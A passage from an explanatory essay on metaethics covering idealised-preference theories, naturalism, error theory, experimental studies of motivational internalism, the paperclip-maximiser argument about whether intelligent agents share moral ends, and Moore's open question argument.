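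This complicates Yudkowsky's claim to be a cognitivist. Arbital says that human brains, before any philosophy, compute "a feeling of rightness" about certain acts and sometimes revise it. Expressivists could accept that description. To get from it to cognitivism, one has to treat the feeling as an estimate of the result of the completed extrapolation, just as a mental tally estimates how many apples there are. Arbital does this as part of what it calls a rescue, which means finding something in the real world for a confused notion to refer to.

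If the rescue works, 'cognitivist' is the correct label. But the rescue requires more than the fact that moral feelings change under argument. Your taste in music will probably change as you hear more music, yet enjoying a song today is not a prediction about what you will enjoy in ten years. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that moral feelings are more like counting than like musical taste. The best reason available is probably that people worry about having got morality wrong but seldom worry about having enjoyed the wrong song.

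### Error theory

Error theorists agree with Firth and Yudkowsky that moral judgments are beliefs. They could also accept everything Railton says about Lonnie and his adviser and still hold that no act is right or wrong, because they think moral claims commit us to something more. Mackie thought this was a kind of non-natural property. Richard Joyce thinks it is a reason to act that applies to everyone regardless of what they want, and that a definition of rightness without it defines something else.

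An idealised-preference theorist can answer the error theorist in two ways. Smith's definition is meant to supply the reasons for everyone that the error theorist asks for, since everyone who was fully rational would share the relevant desires. Railton instead proposes to use moral words without a commitment to such reasons. He can argue that people usually have reasons to care about what is right, and that this is enough for most purposes. Similarly, people kept the word 'whale' after they found out that whales were not fish. Joyce thinks that reasons for everyone are too central to morality to give up, but it is controversial whether any concept has commitments that nobody could revise.

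Error theory is surprisingly hard to state precisely. As Schroeder points out, one can't simply say that all moral claims are false. If it is false that stealing is permissible, then stealing is not permissible, so the moral claim that we are required not to steal is true.

One response is to reject only claims about what is required, which implies that everything is permissible. Another is to say that all moral claims share a false presupposition, just as 'Anna has stopped smoking' and 'Anna has not stopped smoking' both presuppose that Anna used to smoke. An idealised-preference theorist faces the same choice if the ideal agents share no attitudes. Either every claim that something is desirable is false, or 'desirable' presupposes an agreement that does not exist.

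### Are facts about hypothetical minds natural?

If some moral claims are true because of facts about what someone would want, whether those facts are natural depends partly on the definition of "natural". Suikkanen describes three definitions. On the first, natural properties are those we can observe with our senses, such as the shape of a car. On the second, they are those that belong to the causal network of the world, such as the steepness of a hill, which makes a ball roll down it. On the third, they are those that scientists rely on in their best systematic explanations, such as spin and charge in physics.

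We can get evidence about what Lonnie-Plus would want even though nobody can observe him, just as we know from breaking similar windows and studying glass that an unbroken window would shatter if a brick hit it. For example, we could tell travellers like Lonnie that they are dehydrated and see what they want then. The evidence gets weaker as the idealisation becomes more extreme. No one has come close to knowing all the non-moral facts, so a claim about how Firth's observer would react goes far beyond anything we could test. This makes the claim hard to know, but it doesn't make it a claim about something outside nature.

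If Firth's analysis of 'right' is correct, we can discover by reflection, without experiments, that right acts are the ones ideal observers would approve of. This is awkward for naturalism, because it is odd to call such a discovery a scientific result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral naturalism suggests separating particular moral facts from moral principles. Even if we know the general principle a priori, we would have to investigate empirically whether ideal observers would approve of a particular tax. A philosopher can therefore call moral properties natural and leave open whether moral principles are.

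One test of these theories is whether the facts they identify as moral can cause anything. Railton's theory does well because he takes an objective interest to consist in facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, such as the dehydration that makes him feel ill. The wants of Lonnie-Plus have no effects, since Lonnie-Plus does not exist. Railton extends the idea to rightness. A society that disregards the interests of many of its members may be more likely to have a revolution, so its injustice can help to explain why one happened. Firth can say that the things his imaginary observers would disapprove of started a revolution, but not that their disapproval did.

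The causal test is also too broad. A god who answered prayers would be a cause, but few people would call that god natural.

Scientists sometimes explain things by referring to what doesn't exist, such as frictionless surfaces, when real things behave roughly like them. Lonnie's wants fit this pattern, because after enough trips to buy 7-Up they come to resemble the wants that Lonnie-Plus would have for him. Real people rarely behave like omniscient, impartial observers, so psychologists may never need Firth's observer to explain anything. But there are many unremarkable properties that no systematic science needs either, such as being within ten miles of a post office.

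Facts about hypothetical minds therefore look natural if we are generous about how people can discover them, and less clearly so if they have to cause or explain something. (This assumes that the ideal conditions can be described without moral terms, which critics dispute.)

Arbital labels extrapolated volition a naturalist theory, but also describes rightness as the output of a logical function. Which function a person's mind determines is an empirical question that a psychologist or neuroscientist could in principle study. What the function gives for a particular act is closer to a mathematical fact. Nobody sees or hears that 8,633 is 89 × 97, and this fact doesn't cause anything. Mathematical facts may still pass the explanatory test, since physicists rely on mathematics. Anyone who already accepts numbers in a naturalistic picture of the world has no new reason to object to Yudkowsky's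 naturalist label.

'Naturalism' is also used much more loosely. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article recognised a broad sense in which a moral naturalist is anyone who thinks an adequate account of morality can be consistent with a naturalistic position. This includes expressivists, who appeal only to ordinary attitudes such as approval, and error theorists, who add nothing to the natural world. All the idealised-preference theories described so far are naturalist in this sense, but so are their main non-cognitivist rivals.

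### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Frank Jackson has an argument that, if it works, makes moral properties natural whichever moral theory is correct. It starts from supervenience, the claim that two possible worlds cannot have the same natural facts and different moral facts. Suppose two fires are alike in every natural respect, including the motives behind them, their consequences and the people around them. If one was wrong, then so was the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

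1. Take any wrong act and let N₁ stand for all of its natural features. By supervenience, every possible act with N₁ is wrong.
2. Do the same for every other possible wrong act, which gives N₂, N₃ and so on, perhaps without end.
3. Let N be the property of having N₁ *or* N₂ *or* N₃, and so on through the list. Every act with N is wrong, and every wrong act has N, in all possible situations.
4. N is natural, because it is built entirely from natural alternatives.
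5. If two properties go together in all possible situations, they are the same property.
6. So wrongness is N, and wrongness is natural.

For an idealised-preference theorist, the natural features in step 1 have to include facts about minds. If what certain people would want determines whether an act is wrong, a description of the act that left those people out would not settle that question.

Critics have attacked steps 1, 4 and 5. Anyone who thinks that being triangular and being trilateral are different properties will reject step 5, since no figure could have one without the other. Step 5 also has a drawback as well as a benefit for idealised-preference theorists, many of whom want to say that things are good *because* ideal observers would approve of them. An opponent might reply that the observers never make mistakes and would approve of things *because* they are good. Both agree that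 goodness and the observers' approval necessarily go together, so step 5 implies that they are talking about a single property. They would then have to describe their disagreement as being about what explains what, rather than about which property goodness is.

Many philosophers doubt step 4 because they think an endless list of alternatives is not a property, or at least not a natural one. Jackson replies that nobody finds baldness mysterious, even though there may be infinitely many ways to have too little hair and we could never write them all down. He accepts that some lists are too jumbled to play any causal role, but denies that the moral ones must be. Idealised-preference theorists can say what the items on the list have in common, namely that ideal observers would disapprove of all of them. However, if that shared feature is natural, the theory is naturalist without Jackson's argument.

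Supervenience is widely accepted, but Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen deny it in the strong form that step 1 requires. In their view, moral principles hold with a weaker kind of necessity, so there could be a world naturally just like ours in which different acts were wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist, accepts supervenience but thinks only naturalists have a good reason to. If Sturgeon is right, the argument will not persuade anyone who isn't already a naturalist.

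### Is any of this realism?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral naturalism, revised in 2024, defines the view as requiring stance-independent moral facts, so it counts constructivism and relativism as rivals. Taken literally, this definition excludes most idealised-preference theories. If an act is right because certain people would approve of it, its rightness depends on attitudes, even though those attitudes are hypothetical.

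The same article nevertheless discusses Railton at length as a naturalist, and mentions Smith's 1994 theory alongside Jackson's. Railton described a person's good as "objective, though relational". Being nourishing is objective and relational in the same way, since grass nourishes cows but not people, whatever anyone thinks about grass. The article defends Railton similarly, on the grounds that what Lonnie-Plus would choose depends on objective facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances.

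The comparison with food is not quite exact, because Lonnie's constitution includes what he cares about. He wants to feel better, and so does Lonnie-Plus. If Lonnie were an ascetic who valued thirst as a spiritual discipline, and would still value it with full information, clear liquids might not be in his interest even if he were just as dehydrated. His good seems to depend partly on his deeper desires, though not on what he thinks about clear liquids.

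Railton denies that the adviser's wants make anything good for Lonnie. The encyclopedia's article objects that something else must then explain why facts about hydration count towards Lonnie's good. If the adviser's wants did explain this, his good would depend on an attitude after all. Railton can be a realist in the strict sense only if he explains it without appealing to what anyone would want.

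Yudkowsky's claim to have saved realism relies on a weaker criterion, given on Arbital, which requires only that there be a fact of the matter about how right something is. His theory meets that criterion. Suppose a pill would make you want to kill people. On Yudkowsky's theory, taking it would not make killing right. You would just want something other than what is right. Once a person's way of deciding has fixed the standard for what is right, changes in their wishes no more alter that standard than they alter arithmetic. But the standard was still fixed by the person's mind, and Marco's mind and his neighbour's may have fixed different ones. Many realists want a single fact about the warehouse that could show Marco or his neighbour to be mistaken, and the theory does not guarantee that such a fact exists.

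Some of the dispute over whether these theories are realist is only about words. Two philosophers might agree that there are moral truths, that nobody's present opinions make them true, and that the reactions of ideal observers do. If one calls this realism and the other doesn't, they disagree only about the word. They would have a real disagreement if only one of them thought that the observers merely detect what is right, or that different people have different standards.

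### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers lists its 2020 survey as the most recent, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) took part. About four-fifths of them described their tradition as analytic, so the results are weak evidence of what philosophers in other traditions think. The PhilPapers figures below cover those who accepted or leaned towards each view, and exclude anyone who skipped a question or did not know the topic well enough.

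| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | Cognitivism 69.3%, non-cognitivism 20.7% | 1,636 |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62.1%, moral anti-realism 26.1% | 1,719 |
| Morality | Naturalist realism 31.6%, non-naturalism 26.6%, constructivism 20.8%, expressivism 10.6%, error theory 5.3% | 1,024 |
| Naturalism in philosophy generally | Naturalism 50.2%, non-naturalism 31.1% | 1,549 |

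The five-way question about morality was optional for most respondents, so it may have attracted people with a special interest in ethics. The share who chose expressivism on it is about half the share who chose non-cognitivism on the simpler question. The different mix of respondents might explain this, or some non-cognitivists may not think of themselves as expressivists.

None of the survey's questions mentions idealised preferences. A philosopher who agreed with Railton would probably have picked naturalist realism. One who agreed with Firth could reasonably have picked either naturalist realism or constructivism, depending on whether they thought realism allows moral facts to depend on hypothetical attitudes. The realist and constructivist groups may therefore both include people who define the good by what someone would want, and the survey gives no way to count them.

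## Must a person who sees what is right be moved to do it?

If judging an act right means holding a belief about what someone would want, it isn't obvious why the judgment should move anybody to act. You can believe that your grandfather would have wanted you to become a dentist and feel no pull towards dentistry. This makes trouble for cognitivists, because each of the following claims is plausible and it is hard to see how they could all be true:

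- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Anyone who judges an act right must have some motivation to do it.
- Beliefs do not motivate anyone without the help of a separate desire.

The claim about beliefs and desires is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) point out in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* that philosophers have combined it with the claim about motivation to argue that cognitivism is false. Idealised-preference theorists who want to remain cognitivists have to weaken or reject another claim on the list. Smith's book *The Moral Problem* takes its title from this puzzle.

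### Three theses called 'internalism'

Judgment internalism, in its simplest form, is the claim that a person who makes a moral judgment must be motivated to act on it. Philosophers also use 'internalism' for a thesis about a person's reasons or what is good for them, and sometimes for a thesis about moral arguments.

Bernard Williams defended internalism about reasons in his 1979 paper *Internal and External Reasons*. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what they already care about, could lead them to want to do it. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because its men have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of clear thinking from his own concerns would make him want to enlist, then in Williams's view he has no reason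 to.

In Williams's account of reasons, deliberation can correct mistakes. He described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that really contains petrol. The man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, even though he wants to. Williams's account is therefore quite close to an idealised-preference theory.

Railton made a similar claim about a person's good in *Facts and Values*, another paper from 1986. He argued that if something is good for you, you would find it at least somewhat attractive if you were rational and well informed. A theory that denied this would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If a theory implied that opera was good for someone who would be bored by it however much they learned about it, Railton would count this as evidence against the theory.

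Arbital uses 'moral internalism' for the intuition that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone. On this view, if someone can reject an argument without making a clear mistake, the argument must rest on some private or selfish consideration. This thesis might be better called universal persuasiveness.

Someone can reject universal persuasiveness and still accept judgment internalism. If a mind never made moral judgments, no moral argument would move it, so universal persuasiveness would be false. Judgment internalism could still be true, because that mind would never judge something right and remain unmoved. Arbital labels extrapolated volition "externalist / not internalist" because universal persuasiveness fails. That failure alone doesn't settle whether a person who judges an act right must have some motivation to do it, or whether people's reasons depend on their motives.

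### The amoralist

The usual argument against judgment internalism appeals to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example is a man called Patrick, who knew the right thing to do but "could not have cared less". Michael Stocker described a politician who once devoted himself to relieving suffering all over the world but now cares only about his family and close friends. He knows he could still help other people a great deal, but he no longer wants to.

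Some internalists reply that amoralists don't really make moral judgments. R. M. Hare suggested that they use moral words in an 'inverted commas' sense, so that when they call something 'wrong', they mean roughly that it is what other people call wrong. Similarly, someone who rejects a religion can still say accurately which foods are unclean according to its rules.

Other internalists weaken their thesis. Conditional internalists require motivation only in people who meet some further condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. This allows for a severely depressed person who thinks they ought to visit a sick friend but has no desire to go. Communal internalists require only that the person belong to a society in which moral judgments generally motivate people.

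Both sides claim that ordinary people would describe the amoralist as they do. In 2002 Shaun Nichols tested this by telling 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and 85% said that John really understands that hurting people is wrong. When Björnsson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people recruited online, only 48% said he does.

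Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, gave six short scenarios to 176 people, nearly all students. In the simplest, Anna watches a television programme about a famine and has no motivation to give money. Asked whether Anna could still think she is morally required to give, 76% said yes. When the story added that she was mentally healthy, 79% said yes. The figure was also 79% when she was deeply depressed, though it should have been much higher if people's concept of moral judgment were conditionally internalist. In a follow-up study, 81% accepted that there could be a whole society whose members think certain acts are morally required but are never motivated to do any of them, which counts against communal internalism.

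The exception was a version in which Anna is a psychopath, where only 42% said yes. The researchers suspect that many participants think psychopaths can't make moral judgments, perhaps because they lack empathy.

Björnsson and colleagues objected to the word 'could', because someone might answer no if they thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that Anna holds the moral view. This would explain some of the noes, but not why most people said yes. They therefore asked whether Anna does hold the view. In their main story, she is buying a phone and choosing between two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but she has no desire at all to take it and tells the cashier she doesn't care which she gets.

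The researchers varied the explanation for Anna's indifference. In another case, she wants the phone that doesn't help the children, struggles with herself, buys it and feels guilty. Each group judged either whether Anna "understands" or whether she "believes" that her choice is morally wrong.

| Anna's situation | 'Understands': yes | 'Believes': yes |
|---|---|---|
| Has some moral motivation but gives in to a stronger desire | 85% | 80% |
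| Is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Is indifferent for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |
| Calls acts 'wrong' only because other people do | 51% | 45% |

Each group had only 33 to 88 people, and some of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Still, in their answers about belief, people seem to assume that a moral belief will motivate the person who holds it, and they are more willing to make an exception when they know what has gone wrong. Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist understanding of moral judgment, probably a conditional one.

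They discount many of the yes answers because of the last row. If 45% say Anna believes her choice is wrong even when she is only following other people's usage, saying she "believes" it may not mean much. But the researchers also asked some people whether Anna "herself thinks" it is wrong. Only 20% said yes when she was following other people's usage, compared with 49% when she lacked empathy. So many participants apparently could tell the two cases apart and still counted the Anna who lacked empathy as a real amoralist.

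*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing thin belief, which only requires taking something to be true, from thick belief, which also involves something like emotional endorsement or active support. In one experiment, Michael, a frustrated sandwich-shop employee, remembers all the reasons for being honest about his overtime but is no longer motivated to be honest. 17% of participants said he "believes" he ought to tell the truth, but 76% of another group said that "at least on some level" he "thinks" he ought to. The paper concludes that internalism is true of thick belief and externalism of thin belief, and that the debate is therefore merely verbal.

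To test whether the phrase 'at least on some level' invites a yes about anybody, the experimenters described a politician who had only ever served the rich. Just 6% said that on some level he thinks he ought to help the poor. The phrase may still matter more than the choice of verb, since Björnsson and colleagues got almost the same answers with 'herself thinks' as with 'believes' when Anna lacked empathy. The gap between thick and thin belief also appeared for a copy editor who has stopped caring about comma splices (65% against 87%), which suggests that whatever connects belief with motivation in these cases is not special to morality.

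Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, investigated why people are more willing to say that an amoralist 'understands' that an act is wrong than that the amoralist 'believes' it. To test whether 'understands' only credits the amoralist with knowing what society condemns, Shields used abortion and recreational marijuana, and had the characters agree that there is no consensus about them. He counted only the 77 of 400 participants who themselves thought the act wrong, and the gap remained. In another study, 139 participants expected more guilt from a woman who 'believes' that she is doing wrong than from one who 'understands' it. This small difference may mean that people associate moral belief with moral emotion.

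### What the intuitions can show

These experiments concern how people use words such as 'believes', so they are relevant to internalism if it is a claim about our concept of moral judgment, as Strandberg and Björklund interpret it. Internalism might instead be a claim about what moral judgments are, in the way that chemistry tells us what water is. We would then have to study how moral thinking works, including in people whose motivation has broken down. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions patients with damage to the front of the brain as a challenge to strong internalism, because they may have kept their moral beliefs but lost the motivation that normally comes with them. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, doubts that there is a single answer, since moral judgments may not all motivate in the same way.

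Smith has an argument for internalism that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to amoralists. Suppose you have always planned to vote for one party, and a friend convinces you that it would be right to vote for the other. If you are a good person, your motivation will change too. An externalist has to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks someone moved mainly by this desire has a kind of moral fetish, because good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love. Externalists can reply that a person can have both kinds of concern. Someone who loves their children may also want to be a good parent, and this second desire helps when they discover they have been doing something badly.

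Philosophers were divided almost evenly between internalism and externalism in the 2020 survey. According to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 12% of the 1,429 who answered were undecided, and 6% found the question too unclear to answer. Björnsson and colleagues report that in an earlier PhilPapers survey, 45 of 102 metaethicists favoured internalism and 37 favoured externalism. The 2020 question offered only the two names, so those who chose internalism presumably include people who hold only a conditional version of it.

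### The paperclip maximiser

Arbital's argument against universal persuasiveness uses a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is very good at discovering facts and at finding effective ways to reach its goal. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A paperclip maximiser could exist.
2. No moral argument would persuade it to stop making paperclips.
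3. It would not be making a mistake in ignoring these arguments.
4. If universal persuasiveness is true, a moral argument is valid only if it would persuade every mind that is not making a mistake.
5. So if universal persuasiveness is true, no argument against turning everything into paperclips is valid.
6. At least one such argument is valid.
7. So universal persuasiveness is false.

'Persuade' here has to mean changing what the machine does, because the machine might be perfectly persuadable if persuading it only meant getting it to accept a conclusion. On Yudkowsky's theory, the machine doesn't disagree with anyone about what is right. It could correctly work out that killing everyone for their raw materials would be unjust, and still do it because that would produce more paperclips.

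A defender of universal persuasiveness could deny step 6 and say that there are no valid moral arguments. Arbital argues that this is pointless, because it gives up everything else we thought about rightness and still wouldn't influence the machine. The defender could instead deny step 3 and insist that any reasonable mind would see that paperclips are pointless. Arbital calls this a word game, because nobody could find a defect in the machine's code that had made it drop a persuasive argument.

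The same machine can also be used against judgment internalism, with a further step. Suppose it has correctly predicted that a person's extrapolated volition would condemn the killing. On Yudkowsky's theory, a judgment of rightness is a belief about the result of extrapolation. The machine then seems to have judged the act wrong, in that person's sense of the word, without being moved at all. An internalist might say that it only knows what humans call wrong, in Hare's inverted-commas sense. Yudkowsky can't easily say this, because his theory doesn't specify anything that a real moral judgment would have and the machine's belief would lack. So 'externalist' is probably the right label in the standard sense too, although Arbital's argument doesn't establish it.

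Williams's thesis about reasons is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. Williams could say that the machine has no reason to spare anybody, since no sound deliberation from its desire for paperclips would lead it to want to spare them. Yudkowsky can agree and still hold that the killing is wrong.

### Would fully rational minds share moral ends?

Smith's 1994 theory implies that step 3 is false. If everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would share certain moral desires, a mind that wants only paperclips must be open to such criticism, even if it has all the facts right and pursues paperclips efficiently. But it is hard to say what the criticism would be. Smith requires a rational person's desires to be coherent and unified, and a single desire for paperclips seems as unified as a set of desires could be. Smith has since given up his original argument that rational agents would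 agree.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that a highly intelligent machine with a complicated goal would tend to become ethical in working out what its goal was.

The argument starts from the fact that even the goal 'maximise paperclips' is vague. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. But learning seems to need a standard of success, and any such standard looks like the real goal. Petersen proposes that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well the machine's possible goals fit with one another and with its beliefs.

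Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen illustrates this with the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and try to cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, which puts her in conflict with her future self. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen extends this requirement backwards to the machine's designers, and then to everyone whose goals are connected with theirs. He suggests that looking for a coherent set of goals among all of these people plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning.

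The step from descendants to designers looks like the weakest in Petersen's argument. The machine needs its future selves to cooperate because they will carry out its plans. Once it exists, it doesn't need its designers in the same way, and it could know exactly what they wanted without wanting it too. Petersen accepts that coherence alone might not be enough, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. He also accepts that the argument may fail for a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

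Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the opposite view, that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal. (He excludes goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid.) He argues that to deny this about some goal, you would have to believe that a society with enormous resources and a million years could not design an effective agent that pursued it, and that no process of training or evolution could produce one. The range of goals that intelligent humans have had makes these claims hard to accept.

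Armstrong's claim is about which agents are possible and Petersen's is about which are likely, so both could be right. The paperclip argument requires only that its agent be possible, and a machine with a precise specification of "paperclip" would be enough.

Smith could accept everything Armstrong says. Armstrong counts an agent as intelligent if it is effective at achieving its goals, and Smith can reply that such an agent may still be irrational because it has the wrong goals. The question is whether an agent can be irrational in this way without getting facts wrong or choosing bad means. Arbital's demand for a faulty line of code is a little unfair, since incoherence could be a feature of a whole set of desires. But without an argument that the desire for paperclips would fail some recognisable test of reasoning, calling the machine irrational adds little to saying that we object to its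 goals.

### What each theory implies

Suppose Marco is convinced that burning down the merchant's warehouse is wrong but has no desire to refrain. On Smith's theory, Marco believes that he would want to refrain if his desires were immune to reasoned criticism. His actual desires fall short by his own standards, and a rational person would correct this by acquiring the desire to refrain. Smith therefore holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, a position known as conditional internalism. He uses the same account to solve the puzzle about belief and desire, since a belief about what one would ideally want can rationally require a new desire without containing one.

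Smith's internalism doesn't depend on his claim that all rational agents would agree. Even if everyone's ideal desires differed, Marco would still be failing to live up to his own.

Railton is an externalist about morality. He thinks you might be morally required to be more generous even if this would serve none of your ends or interests. Marco could believe correctly that fully informed, impartial people would condemn the arson, and be unmoved because he doesn't take up their point of view. He need not be irrational. Railton does tie what is good for Marco to his motives, but only to those he would have under better conditions, when an improved version of Marco considers what he would want his actual self to want. Lonnie had an objective interest in clear liquids but wanted only milk, and he could have believed a doctor who told him that he needed clear liquids and still wanted milk.

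Lewis connects value with motivation through a chain of conditions. If something is a value, you are one of 'us', and you are in ideal conditions for imagining it, then you will value it. If you also desire what you desire to desire, you will desire it, and you will pursue it if nothing you want more gets in the way. Lewis thought a connection with fewer conditions would not be credible, but that no connection at all would be even less credible. The chain starts from something being a value, rather than from someone judging that it is, so it is closer to Railton's view of a person's good than to judgment internalism. The chain can break, as it does for Lewis's addict, who values a clear head but doesn't desire one.

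Brandt's definition of a person's good also refers to desires the person may not have yet. He thought that people tend to favour a desire more when they learn it would survive full information, but his definition doesn't guarantee this. He defined moral wrongness by the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in, and he treated whether acting morally is always rational as a further question. His account fits externalism about moral judgment better than internalism.

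The idealised-preference form leaves open whether judgment internalism is true, because a person can believe that they or someone else would want a thing under better conditions without wanting it now. To get judgment internalism, Smith has to add that rationality requires people's desires to match their beliefs about their own ideal desires. A theory like Firth's has no obvious counterpart to this requirement, because the ideal observer is somebody else, and it isn't clearly irrational to ignore a stranger's disapproval, however well informed.

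## Can the meaning of 'good' be analysed?

Firth, Lewis and Smith offered their definitions as analyses, meaning accounts of what speakers already have in mind when they use words such as 'right' and 'valuable'. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody could give a correct analysis of 'good', because he thought that goodness, like yellow, was simple. You can explain what a chimaera is to someone who has never heard of one by listing its parts: a lioness's head and body, a goat's head growing from the middle of its back, and a snake for a tail. Yellow has no parts to list, so you can't explain it in this way to someone who doesn't already know what it is.

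He accused philosophers who identify goodness with some other property, such as pleasantness, of committing the 'naturalistic fallacy'. (PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* notes that people also use this phrase for something different, the attempt to draw moral conclusions from wholly non-moral premises.)

### The open question argument

Moore later admitted that he had presented his argument badly, and philosophers usually discuss a tidied version. Let N stand for any description in natural terms, such as 'pleasant':

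1. If 'good' means N, then anyone who understands both expressions can see on reflection that whatever is N is good.
2. For every N, a person can understand both expressions, reflect, and still sensibly ask, "This is N, but is it good?"
3. So 'good' does not mean N.
4. If two words differ in meaning, they name different properties.
5. So goodness is not the property of being N.

If you know what "vixen" means and you know that an animal is a female fox, you can't sensibly wonder whether it is a vixen. But you can know that an evening of malicious gossip was pleasant and still wonder whether it was good.

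The argument also seems to work against idealised-preference theories. Suppose Marco learns that he would still want to burn down the merchant's warehouse if he were fully informed. He might ask, "I would want this if I were fully informed, but is it good?" He doesn't seem confused about the word 'good'. More facts about his wants wouldn't help him, because he already accepts that he would want the fire.

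One definition Moore himself tested was that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* points out that "Is it good to desire to desire A?" would then mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?" Nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind.

This is close to the definition Lewis defended in 1989. Pigden reports in *Desiring to Desire* that, before his talk, Lewis jokingly called himself the person Moore had warned people about. According to Pigden, Moore's actual target was Bertrand Russell, who had suggested the definition in an 1897 paper to a secret society that he and Moore belonged to.

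Pigden separates the open question argument from another argument in the same chapter. According to the second argument, if 'good' means 'pleasant', then 'pleasure is good' only means that pleasure is pleasant, which gives nobody a reason to pursue pleasure. This is a reasonable objection to defining 'good' in order to recommend something. But Russell and Lewis were trying to explain why people who think a thing is good are often motivated to pursue it, not urging anyone to pursue whatever they desire to desire. Smith's definition has a similar purpose, so he too has to answer only the open question argument.

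Moore's test can also rule out definitions that use moral words. In 1903, Moore defined what a person ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts, Russell pointed out that this fails by Moore's own standard, because someone who says we ought to produce the most good doesn't just mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore soon gave up the definition.

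Many philosophers now reject step 4, because 'water' and 'H2O' differ in meaning but name the same substance. But if step 3 is true, an analytic reduction fails even if the rest of the argument does too. Brandt and Railton can accept step 3, because they propose new uses for existing words.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore begs the question. A hedonist who thinks that 'good' means 'pleasant' will not agree that "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is an open question, so Moore can't use its openness as a premise against them.

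This complaint would be fair if 'open' meant 'not settled by the meanings of the words'. But step 2 only requires that competent speakers can reflect on the question and still find it worth asking, and we can check that without deciding who is right about the meaning. Even convinced hedonists would probably admit that 'pleasure is good' doesn't strike them as empty the way 'pleasure is pleasure' does. The argument then depends mostly on step 1, the claim that a correct definition would be obvious on reflection.

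### Definitions that are not obvious

Step 1 leads to the paradox of analysis, because if a correct definition had to be obvious, no analysis could be both correct and informative. Moore spent much of his career analysing concepts, and Pigden remarks that this work would have been pointless if the premise were true.

Smith explains how people could use a word perfectly well without recognising its definition. In Suikkanen's summary, we seldom learn words from definitions. We learn to sort cars from other things, for example, and we may not be aware of the standard we follow. Similarly, English speakers say 'a big red car' and not 'a red big car', but few could state the grammatical rule. Someone might likewise have learned to call things good according to whether a better-informed version of themselves would want them, without ever having thought about such a version.

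Arbital defends extrapolated volition against Moore in the same way. The theory doesn't require goodness to be *transparently* identical to what a person's extrapolated volition would favour. Someone might have to think for a long time and consider many arguments before seeing that the two are the same.

Nobody could complete the extrapolation, so Marco doesn't know what his extrapolated volition would favour. This explains why he can wonder whether burning down the warehouse is right, but it wouldn't answer Moore, because Marco could take it as settled that his extrapolated volition favours burning it down and still ask whether doing so is right. By contrast, someone who accepts that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can't still wonder whether it is prime, unless they don't know what 'prime' means. Yudkowsky therefore needs to claim that the identity between being right and being favoured by one's extrapolated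 volition is itself hard to see.

One counter-reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to W. D. Ross, is that people who accept a correct analysis normally come to see, eventually, that it only spells out what they meant. This doesn't seem to happen with 'good'. Even to someone completely convinced that only pleasure is good, 'pleasure is good' would still look like a claim about pleasure rather than an explanation of what 'good' means.

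This is less damaging to idealised-preference theories than to hedonism, because their definition is unfinished. Philosophers still disagree about how much information the ideal person should have and which of that person's attitudes counts. If a definition is vague or slightly wrong, people will naturally keep doubting it, even if something close to it is correct. But Firth published his analysis in 1952, and it still doesn't seem obviously true by definition, as "a vixen is a female fox" does.

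Another way to defend a definition is to explain why Moore's question would seem open even if it weren't. 'Alice is poor but she is honest' is true in exactly the same situations as 'Alice is poor and she is honest', but 'but' suggests that poor people aren't usually honest. Perhaps calling something good similarly suggests that the speaker favours it, although this is not part of the word's literal meaning. We might then hesitate to call something good just because it is N, even if 'good' literally means N. But Suikkanen notes that if such suggestions influence what we are willing to call good, our judgments about particular cases become a less reliable guide to what the word means.

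### A weaker argument against ideal desires

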